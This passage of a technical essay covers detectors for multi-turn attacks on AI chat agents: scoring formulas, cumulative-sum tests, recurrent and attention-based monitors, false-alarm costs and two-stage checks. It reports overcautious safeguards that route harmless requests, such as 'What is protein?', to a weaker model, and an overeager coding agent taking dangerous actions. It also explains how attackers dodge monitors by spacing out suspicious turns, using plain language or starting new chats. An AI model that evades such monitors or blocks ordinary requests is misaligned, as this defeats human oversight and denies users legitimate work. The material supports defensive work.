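For four turns that each score 0.5, the weights are 1, 4/3, 5/3 and 2, which add up to 6. The weighted scores add up to 3, so the weighted average is 3/6, or 0.5. The average stays at 0.5 however many such turns the customer adds, so a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would never trigger.

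Changing the weights doesn't help, because an average is never higher than the highest number in it. If no single turn reaches the threshold, the average can't either. Corll tried the weighted average on nine short attacks written by hand. Five had a suspicious phrase in every user message and still scored only 0.3 to 0.5.

### Peak plus accumulation

Corll designed a replacement for proxies, programs that sit between an application and a language model and inspect every request. Calling a second model there would add 100 to 500 milliseconds per request, and an attacker could try to manipulate that model too. The proxy therefore only looks for phrases, in four categories with fixed weights:

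- telling the model it is now in a different role or mode (0.5);
- planting an instruction for later use (0.4);
- claiming that someone has already given permission (0.3);
- asking the model to try getting round a rule (0.3).

A fifth category, for repeated messages, has a weight of 0.2. A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The conversation's score is

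score = peak + ρ × m + δ × (c − 1) + β₁ + β₂

Here peak is the highest turn score, m is the share of turns that match any category, and c is the number of different categories matched. If nothing matches, the term with c is 0. The persistence factor ρ is 0.45 and the diversity factor δ is 0.15. The bonus β₁ is 0.2 if scores rose steadily over at least the last three turns, and the bonus β₂ is 0.7 if the user sent at least four messages in a row that each closely resembled the one before. Each bonus is otherwise 0. The proxy blocks the request at a score of 0.7 or more. Repetition alone is therefore enough to block a request, possibly one from an honest customer who keeps resending a long complaint.

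Corll gives three worked examples, each with four user turns.

| Turn scores | Categories | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.4125 | Allowed |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.875 | Blocked |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95 | Blocked |

The weighted average would give the last conversation 0.5 and the one above it only 0.23. The new formula exceeds the ceiling because it adds persistence to the peak. However, m is the share of suspicious turns, not their number, so a conversation's length doesn't affect its score. Two suspicious turns out of two score the same as twenty out of twenty.

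Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 legitimate conversations. It caught 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and flagged 121 legitimate conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.20%. The legitimate conversations included 10,000 real chats from WildChat, all marked non-toxic. Many of the false alarms came from role-play, fiction and discussions of what AI can do.

The attacks are less realistic. Corll wrote nine of them and assembled the other 579 from sentences in a collection of single-message attacks, choosing sentences from the categories the detector looks for. The recall figure therefore shows that the formula adds up matches sensibly, but not that the phrase lists would recognise an attacker's own wording. Corll reports tuning the settings on separate data, yet gives the same conversation counts for tuning and the final test, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

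Recall depended sharply on the persistence factor, ρ. When Corll raised ρ from 0.375 to 0.4, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Recall jumped because an attack that matches one category of weight 0.3 at every turn scores 0.3 + ρ, so the change moved all such attacks from 0.675 to 0.7 and across the threshold together. Real attackers would not all be equally persistent, so their scores would be more spread out and recall would probably rise more gradually.

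The formula caught none of the attacks in two other datasets, one of gradual escalation and one of social engineering. Corll left both out of the main results, considering them beyond what phrase matching can do. These conversations use ordinary language, so every turn scores 0, and no method of combining the scores can trigger an alarm. The shop conversation would probably go undetected for the same reason.

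### The cumulative-sum test

Statisticians met a similar problem in factories, where a machine can slip out of adjustment by too little to show in any one product. In 1954 E. S. Page published a test that keeps a running total, now known as the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM. For conversations, it can be written as

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The total G starts at 0, and x(t) is the suspicion score of turn t. The allowance k is a little higher than an ordinary turn's score, so ordinary turns lower the total and suspicious ones raise it. The detector triggers an alarm when G reaches the threshold h. The table shows two invented customers, with k = 0.3 and h = 0.6.

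| Turn | Persistent customer: score | Total | One odd message: score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | **0.6** | 0.2 | 0 |

The persistent customer sets off the alarm at turn 6 without ever scoring above 0.5. The other customer has a higher peak, 0.7, but that customer's total falls back to 0 within three turns. A customer who scored 0.5 at every turn, a case an average would miss, would set off the alarm at turn 3.

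Without the floor at 0, earlier good behaviour would delay the alarm. Ten friendly turns that each score 0.1 would take the total to −2, and a customer who then scored 0.5 at every turn would reach the alarm level in 13 turns instead of three. A customer who completes an innocent errand first would benefit most from this delay.

Such a test is judged by its average run length to a false alarm and its detection delay. The first is the average number of turns before an alarm when nothing is wrong, and the second is the number of turns between the start of an attack and the alarm. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, Lorden was the first to frame the problem as limiting the worst-case delay while keeping the average run length at or above a chosen minimum. *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025) explains that the cumulative-sum test is the best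 possible by this standard if the exact distributions of scores before and after the change are known.

In that ideal version, each turn adds the logarithm of how many times likelier its score is in an attack than in a legitimate conversation. No separate allowance is needed. The average run length is then at least e^h, and the delay is roughly h divided by the average amount that an attack turn adds. If that amount were 0.5, for example, the delay would be roughly 2h turns.

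| Alarm level h | Turns between false alarms | Typical delay | Chance of a false alarm in ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | At least 100 | About 9 turns | At most 10% |
| 6.9 | At least 1,000 | About 14 turns | At most 1% |

Raising the alarm threshold to make false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by fewer than five turns. That delay is well worth accepting on a factory line that runs all day, but the shop's refund attack is over after ten turns, so the alarm would usually come too late.

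### Sequential tests in conversations

Yan and colleagues built Page's test into SafeDream, the detector that also simulates how a conversation might continue. The detector converts each turn's risk score r, which lies between 0 and 1, to log-odds:

x(t) = log(r / (1 − r))

In log-odds, a risk of 0.5 becomes 0, a risk of 0.9 becomes about 2.2, and a risk of 0.99 becomes about 4.6, so one very confident score can count as much as several moderate ones. The allowance k is the average log-odds in legitimate conversations. Removing the running total raised recall from 88.7% to 93.8% and triggered the alarm 1.49 turns before the first harmful reply instead of 1.11, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. In this detector, the running total mainly reduces false alarms by waiting for more evidence.

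A running total may not be needed if the score at each turn already takes the earlier turns into account. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared two elaborate sequential tests with a fixed threshold. They gave Llama Guard the conversation up to each turn and raised an alarm the first time its estimated probability of safety fell below the threshold. To choose the threshold, they used labelled conversations and the rule

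(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe conversations in the sample, R is the share of them that the threshold flags, and ε is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. With 199 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. The guarantee holds on average, and only if later conversations resemble the sample.

In conversations where people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, the fixed threshold raised alarms earlier than the sequential tests, although one of those tests caught the most attacks. Every method caught fewer than 80% of them. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor can only be as good as the signal it receives, which is consistent with the zeros in Corll's two excluded datasets.

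Researchers also disagree about what to accumulate. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) describes a system that diverts suspicious requests to a decoy model. It tracks how close each turn in a session comes to the alarm threshold. In Jin's test, the trend of these values separated slow escalation from legitimate conversations better than their accumulated level did. Suppose a security researcher asks questions that all score 0.6. With the invented settings above, a cumulative sum would flag the researcher at turn 2, but a detector looking for a rise would not, because the scores stay flat. On held-out test scripts, the system detected every escalating attack and flagged 8% of legitimate conversations. A language model wrote both the attacks and the legitimate conversations, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence of how the system would perform against human attackers. A trend detector would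 probably also miss a customer who applies the same pressure at every turn.

Short conversations limit all of these methods. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, studied whether software could notice a model's answers getting worse during a 100-turn task. No attacker was involved, but the statistics carry over. Şenol derived the smallest drop in a success rate that a simple test on a window of W turns can reliably detect:

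δ ≥ (z₁ × σ₀ + z₂ × σ₁) / √(m × W)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single turn's outcome before and after the drop, and m is the number of conversations pooled together. The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on how many false alarms and misses the operator accepts. With a starting success rate of 80%, 20 turns, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points. It rises to about 34 points with 10 turns and falls to 10 points when six 20-turn conversations are pooled. The formula assumes independent turns with only two possible outcomes each, so a detector with finely graded scores could do better.

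A detector also needs a baseline for normal behavior. In Şenol's tests, the models' accuracy collapsed within the first 20 turns, before a detector could learn a baseline from the same conversation. When Şenol removed that early collapse, alarm levels set using one model transferred poorly to two others. A shop is better off basing its allowance on many past conversations, as Yan and colleagues did, and setting it again whenever the shop changes the agent's model.

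### From a fixed blend to a small network

Signals of different kinds also have to be combined, and averaging works badly there too. Mishra, Naik and Chukkapalli compute three numbers at each turn: the drift from the customer's stated intent, the trend in the assistant's refusals, and a running measure of what the assistant has disclosed about each person or organisation. The running measure is meant to track information that leaks out piece by piece, such as a home address.

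For disclosures, a program extracts names, places and similar details from each reply and records which of a fixed list of attributes the assistant has revealed. More sensitive details have larger weights, and the share of the list revealed is squared. In a made-up example with six attributes, revealing three gives a factor of 0.25 and revealing five gives 0.69, so the risk grows fastest as the profile nears completion. The refusal signal is based on a straight line fitted to the last six turns, and it rises when refusals become rarer.

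A fixed blend of the three signals, weighted 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, had a ROC-AUC of 0.60 on three kinds of generated attacks and 0.52 when the researchers added two more kinds. The best weights they found raised the 0.52 to 0.78, but only by ignoring drift and giving refusals 95% of the weight. By the paper's estimate, the refusal signal needs at least six turns after the assistant starts to soften. The shop's assistant first refuses at turn seven and issues the refund at turn ten, so the signal would come too late to stop it.

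The researchers did better with a small recurrent network of about 52,000 parameters, which learns how the signals interact. Trained only on generated conversations, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.919 on the human-written attacks and real chats, compared with 0.62 for the highest drift score. On the same conversations, Qwen3Guard, a ready-made guard model, reached 0.997, and a small Llama Guard 3 model reached 0.695. These conversations are too short to show much about signals that accumulate slowly.

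### DeepContext's recurrent state

DeepContext, the detector by Albrethsen and colleagues, replaces the running total with a list of 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state, that a recurrent network updates at every turn. An encoder first turns the new message into an embedding e(t), giving more weight to words that matter for safety. The network then computes two gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1:

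z(t) = σ(W₁e(t) + U₁h(t−1) + b₁)

r(t) = σ(W₂e(t) + U₂h(t−1) + b₂)

The symbol σ stands for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, h(t−1) is the previous state, and the network learns every W, U and b in training. The reset gate r controls how much of the old state goes into a proposed new one:

c(t) = tanh(W₃e(t) + U₃(r(t) ⊙ h(t−1)) + b₃)

where tanh squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1 and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The update gate z then mixes the old state with the proposed one:

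h(t) = (1 − z(t)) ⊙ h(t−1) + z(t) ⊙ c(t)

This resembles the moving averages used to detect topic shifts, except that the network computes new mixing weights for each turn and each entry. A final classifier takes h(t) and e(t) as input and outputs a probability of harm.

The table compares DeepContext with some of the detectors the researchers tested on the same conversations. The last column gives the mean number of turns before detection.

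| Detector | F1 | Recall | Precision | Turns to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 4.24 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.83 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 5.03 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 4.56 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 3.12 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 8.00 |

Precision of 0.86 at this recall implies about 28 false alarms in the 800 legitimate conversations, or 3.5%. Precision would be lower where attacks are rarer. Qwen3Guard looks fastest because it missed nearly two thirds of the attacks and caught mostly obvious ones. The number of turns to detection doesn't show whether the alarm came before the harm, unlike the lead time that Yan and colleagues measured.

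The DeepContext researchers work at Highflame, a vendor of AI security software, and chose both the test and the competitors. DeepContext had trained on other conversations from three of the test's sources. The attacks were also longer than the legitimate conversations, a difference that inflated Ozmen and Majumdar's first results. An independent test with matched lengths could shrink DeepContext's lead considerably. Its speed is more credible. It takes 19 milliseconds per turn because it never rereads the conversation. The models in the comparison that could read the full history did no better with it than with the last five turns.

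### Attention over messages

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a detector that keeps the recent messages instead of one summary. A model that read 24 messages of 256 tokens as a single text would have to compare about 37.7 million pairs of tokens in every layer, so the detector processes the conversation in two stages.

1. An encoder reads each message separately and produces one summary of the message and one list of numbers for each token. This needs about 1.6 million comparisons per layer.
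2. A smaller network compares the summaries with each other, which can reveal escalation or a return to a refused subject. It also looks back at individual tokens in any message, then weights the messages by importance and outputs a probability that the conversation is an attack.

The researchers removed parts of the second stage to see what each contributes.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
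|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Looks back at tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Plain average of summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Comparing messages with each other detects most of the attacks, and seeing the exact words removes nearly half of the false alarms. Averaging fails here much as it did with scores.

The full detector had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, a general model that caught 78.3% of the attacks and flagged 5.8% of legitimate conversations. Hu and colleagues assembled the benchmark themselves, partly from synthetic conversations, although they removed any that overlapped with the training data. They included legitimate conversations that grow more complex or change subject as an attack does. The main results come from judging each conversation up to its last user message, so they don't show how early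 the detector would have raised the alarm.

### How old evidence fades

A detector has to let old evidence fade, or every long conversation would eventually set it off. The four methods do this differently.

| Method | What happens to an old suspicious turn |
|---|---|
| Peak plus accumulation | The peak remains, but each harmless turn lowers the share of suspicious ones |
| Cumulative sum | Each turn that scores below the allowance reduces the total |
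| DeepContext | The update gate gradually overwrites it, at a rate learned in training |
| Hierarchical detector | It disappears once 24 newer messages have arrived |

Attackers can evade any of these methods by putting harmless turns between the suspicious ones. In the invented cumulative-sum example, if a customer's scores alternate between 0.5 and 0.1, the total just alternates between 0.2 and 0. Under Corll's peak-plus-accumulation rules, an attack that matches a category of weight 0.3 at every turn scores 0.75 and is caught, but one that matches at three turns out of four scores 0.6375 and is missed.

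DeepContext has no fixed number of turns after which it forgets earlier ones, so an attacker can't wait for that point. If the gate replaced 10% of the state at each turn, 12% of an old entry would remain after 20 turns; at 30%, less than 3% would remain after ten turns. The network could also learn to keep some entries almost unchanged. Neither an attacker nor the operator can read the rate from the design, so the operator has to measure it by inserting harmless turns into known attacks. The hierarchical detector does have a fixed limit, which is public. It also reads only the first 256 tokens of each message.

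Operators can lengthen the memory of the cumulative sum by reducing its allowance. Attackers then gain less by waiting, but honest customers with unusual requests also build up a total. Operators could keep only selected evidence, but *Magnet* (2026), which deals with misuse spread over several sessions, argues that no principled rule can determine in advance which harmless-looking fragment will matter later. *Magnet* instead tracks what the system's outputs and tool calls have enabled a user to do, on the grounds that attackers can easily disguise their intent.

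A shop can apply the same idea to events in its own records. Its suspicion about turn five may fade, but it can keep a record of a refused refund, or of a payment account added mid-conversation, on the customer's file for as long as the order is open. None of the four methods in the table carries its score into a new conversation, so without such a record a customer can reset all four scores by starting a new chat.

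## What false alarms cost

A defence that checks more of a conversation, or retains it for longer, has more chances to flag an honest customer by mistake. An error rate that looks negligible for one turn can become serious over a whole conversation. Where attacks are rare, most alarms will be about people who did nothing wrong.

### Small error rates over many turns

Under the any-turn rule, a conversation escapes an alarm only if the detector passes every turn. If the detector wrongly flags a legitimate turn with probability p, and each error is independent of the others, the share of legitimate conversations it flags after n turns is

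F = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the detector's false alarm rate per turn (p) is 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation (F) is 4.9% after five turns, 9.6% after ten and 18.2% after 20. To keep F at 1% for 20-turn conversations, the shop would need a detector that raises a false alarm on about one turn in 2,000.

Real errors tend to cluster on the same customers, as they would in the agreement counter. Rolling windows add to the clustering, because with W = 5 a single odd message can appear in five consecutive windows. In an extreme invented example, 95% of customers never cause an error and the other 5% cause one on 20% of their turns, which still averages 1% per turn.

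| | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20-turn conversations flagged | 18.2% | 4.9% |
| Customers flagged at least once in ten such conversations | 86.6% | 5.0% |

Clustering greatly reduces the number of falsely flagged conversations, but the same customers get the false alarms each time. A customer in the affected group has a 98.8% chance of a false alarm in each 20-turn conversation. So the shop can't work out its false-positive rate from a per-turn error rate. It has to count flagged conversations and check whether the same customers keep appearing.

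In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier tool calls so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of tool calls in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. If errors were independent, a session at that rate would have a 10% chance of at least one false block after about 26 checked calls. At Gusto, a company that uses the product, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of Gusto's blocks were presumably correct, so the 0.4% and 10% figures don't measure the same thing, but they show how an error rate below 1% per action can lead to blocks that many users notice.

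### When attacks are rare

If π is the share of conversations that are attacks, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Corll's phrase-matching detector, which adds persistence to the highest turn score, had a recall of 90.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.20%. Its precision was 81.5% in a test where 5.5% of conversations were attacks. The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to 100,000 conversations with a smaller share of attacks.

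| Share of conversations that are attacks | Attacks caught | Legitimate conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5%, as in the test | 5,010 | 1,140 | 81.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 908 | 1,190 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 1,200 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,200 | 0.8% |

If one in 1,000 conversations contained an attack, the shop would get about 13 false alarms for every attack it caught. Catching every attack would raise precision only from 7.0% to 7.7%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 13%.

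Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting break-ins to computers and networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, about two in every 100,000 log records came from an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate as low as about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

The same thing happens with detectors for AI agents that an attacker has hijacked. One such detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had a ROC-AUC of 0.879, but with its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were real when attacks made up 2% of cases. When attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alerts were real. For a better detector, with a ROC-AUC of 0.936, 23.8% of alerts were real at the 2% rate, but it caught only 68%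 of attacks instead of the intended 80%.

Few operators know how common attacks are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict unethical behaviour, uses 8% as a realistic share of malicious requests, based on earlier studies of chat data. At that rate, Corll's detector would have a precision of 87%. An order-tracking assistant whose customers have identified themselves probably sees far fewer attacks, so its operator should calculate precision for a range of plausible rates.

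An operator can also raise the share of attacks among the conversations it checks by checking fewer of them. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with scams that use synthetic media, suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are more concentrated. If 2% of the shop's conversations involve money going to a new destination, and 80% of attacks are among them (both figures invented), attacks make up 4% of the conversations checked, and precision rises from 7% to 76%. This assumes the false-positive rate stays at 1.20%, which is optimistic, because honest customers who ask for an unusual refund resemble attackers more than other honest customers do.

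### A threshold that failed on real conversations

An operator can rely on a false-positive rate only if the test conversations resemble the real ones. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* demonstrates this with a scanner that scores windows of user messages by their effect on a model's gradients. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on 183 legitimate conversations written by a model, then applied it unchanged to 2,000 real conversations from WildChat.

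| Scanner | Synthetic legitimate conversations flagged | Real legitimate conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three-turn window | 8.7% | 90.9% |
| All user messages at once | 15.3% | 90.7% |

The three-turn scanner could still rank real conversations, with a ROC-AUC of 0.76, down from 0.98 on the synthetic set, but its threshold was too low. The synthetic conversations were short and stayed on topic, so they scored lower than real ones. The synthetic test also contained almost three attacks for every legitimate conversation, and with that ratio the threshold with the best F1 score can allow many false alarms.

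Moving the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss most attacks. At a threshold where the three-turn scanner flagged 10% of real conversations, it caught only 40% of attacks. The researchers also tried subtracting the ordinary conversational signal, removing directions typical of harmless text, and building a new reference from multi-turn attacks, but none of these did better than the plain scanner. The threshold also didn't carry over to another model, Qwen2.5 7B, where the scanner flagged between 39% and 83% of the same real conversations, depending on the window.

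Mishra and Naik had a similar failure with their fixed blend of drift, refusal and disclosure signals. With a threshold chosen on CoSafe, the public attack dataset, the blend flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a sample from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. With thresholds set to catch 90% of the attacks in their own test data, their small recurrent network flagged 11.6% of about 1,000 ShareGPT chats, or 20.0% when they calibrated it on paraphrased data, which required a lower threshold. A version trained to ignore stylistic differences between the kinds of test conversation flagged none.

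The shop should therefore set its threshold from its own past conversations, as with the allowance in the cumulative sum, and recheck the threshold if it starts serving a new group of customers.

### Who gets flagged

False alarms fall mainly on people whose ordinary conversations share features with attacks. In Corll's test, those wrongly flagged included role-players who told the model it was now in character, people who asked it to switch to a different mode, and writers whose stories had authority figures in them. The detector wrongly flagged none of 60 test conversations that contained a single suspicious sentence among ordinary turns. Its formula gives more weight to suspicious language that persists, so it is much more likely to flag a novelist who stays with a story for an hour than someone who uses such a phrase once.

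Technical work causes a different kind of error. Albrethsen and colleagues report that their detector's few false positives occurred in complex function-calling conversations, where it sometimes confused instructions telling a model how to use software tools with malicious code. Security professionals have a harder problem because their legitimate work overlaps with an attacker's. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, lists penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), malware analysis and vulnerability research among the activities its monitors may mistake for misuse.

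An average false-alarm rate can hide much higher rates in some groups. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, trained to block help with chemical, biological and other weapons, wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26.05% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection, so some of the errors came from limited understanding of the subject. In the study of hijacked agents, one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of harmless cases chosen to look suspicious.

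Emotional conversations are also prone to false alarms, partly because some systems deliberately treat distress as a reason to intervene. A drift detector is most likely to wrongly flag someone like the shop's traveller, who moves from asking about a coat to asking about a trip and sets off the alarm before the attacker does. In a test with many harmless requests that used alarming words, JDPI, the detector that compares conversations with clusters of harmful text, still flagged 22% of legitimate conversations when it read the whole history.

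### What an alarm should trigger

The software can respond to an alarm in several ways, and they cost a wrongly flagged customer very different amounts.

| Response | What a wrongly flagged customer loses | Main weakness against attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request | The refund or answer, unless there is another way to get it | The attacker learns that this wording failed |
| Reset the conversation | Time spent explaining everything again | The reset may also erase the detector's evidence |
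| Switch to a stricter model | Some quality, and perhaps trust if the switch is hidden | The new model may read the same persuasive history |
| Remove some permissions | Only the actions removed | Harmful advice remains possible |
| Ask a person to review | Time spent waiting | Reviewers get tired |

The right response depends on precision. If p is the share of alarms that are real, H is the loss from a successful attack and C is the cost of applying the response to an honest customer, a response that always stops the attack is worth using when

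pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a fraudulent refund costs the shop $120 and wrongly blocking a customer costs it $20 in lost goodwill (invented figures). Blocking saves money only if more than 14% of alarms are real, so the shop would lose money by blocking at 7%. An extra identity check that costs $1 in annoyance would save money even if only 1% of alarms were real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes the same point about phone calls: more false alarms can be acceptable when the response is to call someone back before a large transfer than when it is to block routine calls.

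A block does less harm when it leaves the customer an alternative. When auto mode blocks a tool call, Claude Code's agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user. According to Anthropic, a false positive therefore usually leads to one retry, whereas ending the session each time would be a serious problem even at a 0.4% error rate. The shop can similarly refuse the new account and immediately offer the original card.

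Blocking a whole account is much harsher than blocking a single request. OpenAI says it runs extra safety checks on its GPT-5.6 models when a request looks risky. If an account has recently sent many potentially risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, the checks may temporarily run on all its requests, including unrelated ones. For some of its more specialised cybersecurity models, OpenAI warns that an entire organisation can lose access because of suspicious traffic if it hasn't given each end user a separate identifier. With identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings.

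Removing permissions is often the best compromise for an agent that can take actions. Albrethsen and colleagues propose lowering an agent's privileges, cutting off its access to sensitive databases or requiring human approval as risk rises, without ending the session. The shop's assistant could still answer questions and track orders, but could no longer add accounts or issue refunds to new destinations. Most honest customers wouldn't notice, because they wouldn't need either.

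People reviewing an agent's requests approve them too readily. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers refused about 17% of these dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own projects, so a shop's fraud team might well do better. But most of the alarms that team reviewed would be false. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 conversations produce almost 1,300 alarms. Spending five minutes on each would take about 108 hours, 100 of them spent on honest customers.

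### Checking again before blocking

A detector that takes little compute can choose which conversations get a more careful check, and only that check can block anything. In a hypothetical design for the shop, the window detector has Corll's error rates, and each alarm makes a second checker compare the customer's current request with the policy. The second checker passes 95% of legitimate requests and catches 90% of attacks.

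| Out of 100,000 conversations | Attacks | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the window detector | 91 | 1,200 |
| Blocked after the policy re-check | 82 | 60 |

When the policy checker runs only on conversations that the window detector flags, about 58% of the final blocks are real attacks. Blocking on the window detector's alarm alone gives 7%. Running the policy checker on every conversation would block about 5,000 honest customers to stop 90 attacks, a precision below 2%. Combining the stages lowers recall to 82 of the 100 attacks, because each stage misses some and the policy checker never sees conversations that the window detector doesn't flag.

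The calculation assumes that the policy checker errs as often on flagged conversations as on any others. If both stages make mistakes on the same customers, the benefit shrinks. For example, if the checker passed only 80% of the legitimate requests that reached it, 240 honest customers would be blocked instead of 60, and precision would fall to 25%.

Giving the stages different evidence should make their errors less alike. The window detector responds to the tone and direction of the conversation. The policy checker can use the restated request, the policy and the order record, so it should pass a customer who sounds like an attacker but has made no forbidden request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* offers some support for this by comparing a probe, a simple classifier that runs on the protected model's internal activity, with two separate classifiers that run on the text. On attempted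 attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a text classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers.

Figures are available for Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a design of this kind. A quick filter, instructed to lean towards blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer, and the same model then reasons carefully about anything the filter flags.

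| Stage | Legitimate actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful stage cleared about 95% of the legitimate actions that the filter had flagged and kept about 89% of the real dangerous ones flagged, close to the rates in the invented design. Anthropic measured these rates on the full pipeline, so they already include the effect of any tendency of the two stages to make the same mistakes. But the sample of real dangerous actions has only 52 cases, which came from an overeager agent, not from users trying to manipulate it.

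In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it, such as earlier approval of something similar. A checker in the shop could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic doesn't show the classifier the agent's own messages, so that the agent can't argue for its action. Including those messages and the results of tool calls made the classifier worse on a test set. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Withholding the whole conversation from a second checker can therefore create false alarms. A checker that reads the conversation won't necessarily raise fewer, though. With Policy-Guard, the share of legitimate shop tasks completed fell from 92.7% to 85.9%.

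### Refusal rates in deployed systems

Few companies publish false-positive rates, and those that do count different things. These are Anthropic's figures.

| System | What Anthropic counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Additional refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, December 2025 | Requests flagged in real traffic | 0.05% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Legitimate tool calls blocked | 0.4% |
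| Claude Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Sessions in which a request went to a weaker model | Under 5% |

The second figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system scored requests without acting on its verdicts. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports it as an 87% drop from the first system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* shows a smaller improvement over the older design. The researchers' own version of that design flagged 0.073% of production traffic, and an intermediate two-stage version flagged 0.036%, less than the final system. The final system's clearer advantages were its lower running cost and its resistance to attack. In tests, people found 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts against the final system, compared with about 0.019 for the older design.

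If 0.05% of requests trigger a false alarm and the errors are independent, about 1% of conversations with 20 requests would be affected. These classifiers also target a narrow set of subjects, mainly weapons, that most users never mention. A shop's policy covers the subjects nearly every customer comes to discuss, so its detector has many more chances to make a mistake.

Anthropic set a cautious threshold for Fable 5. At launch, requests that its classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to attempts to copy the model went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" went to the weaker model the day after the announcement.

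The rate was under 5% overall but varied widely between tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. In July 2026, Fable 5 returned from a 19-day suspension with a new classifier that Anthropic warned could flag legitimate coding. The testing group BridgeMind then found that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and blamed frequent fallbacks, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*.

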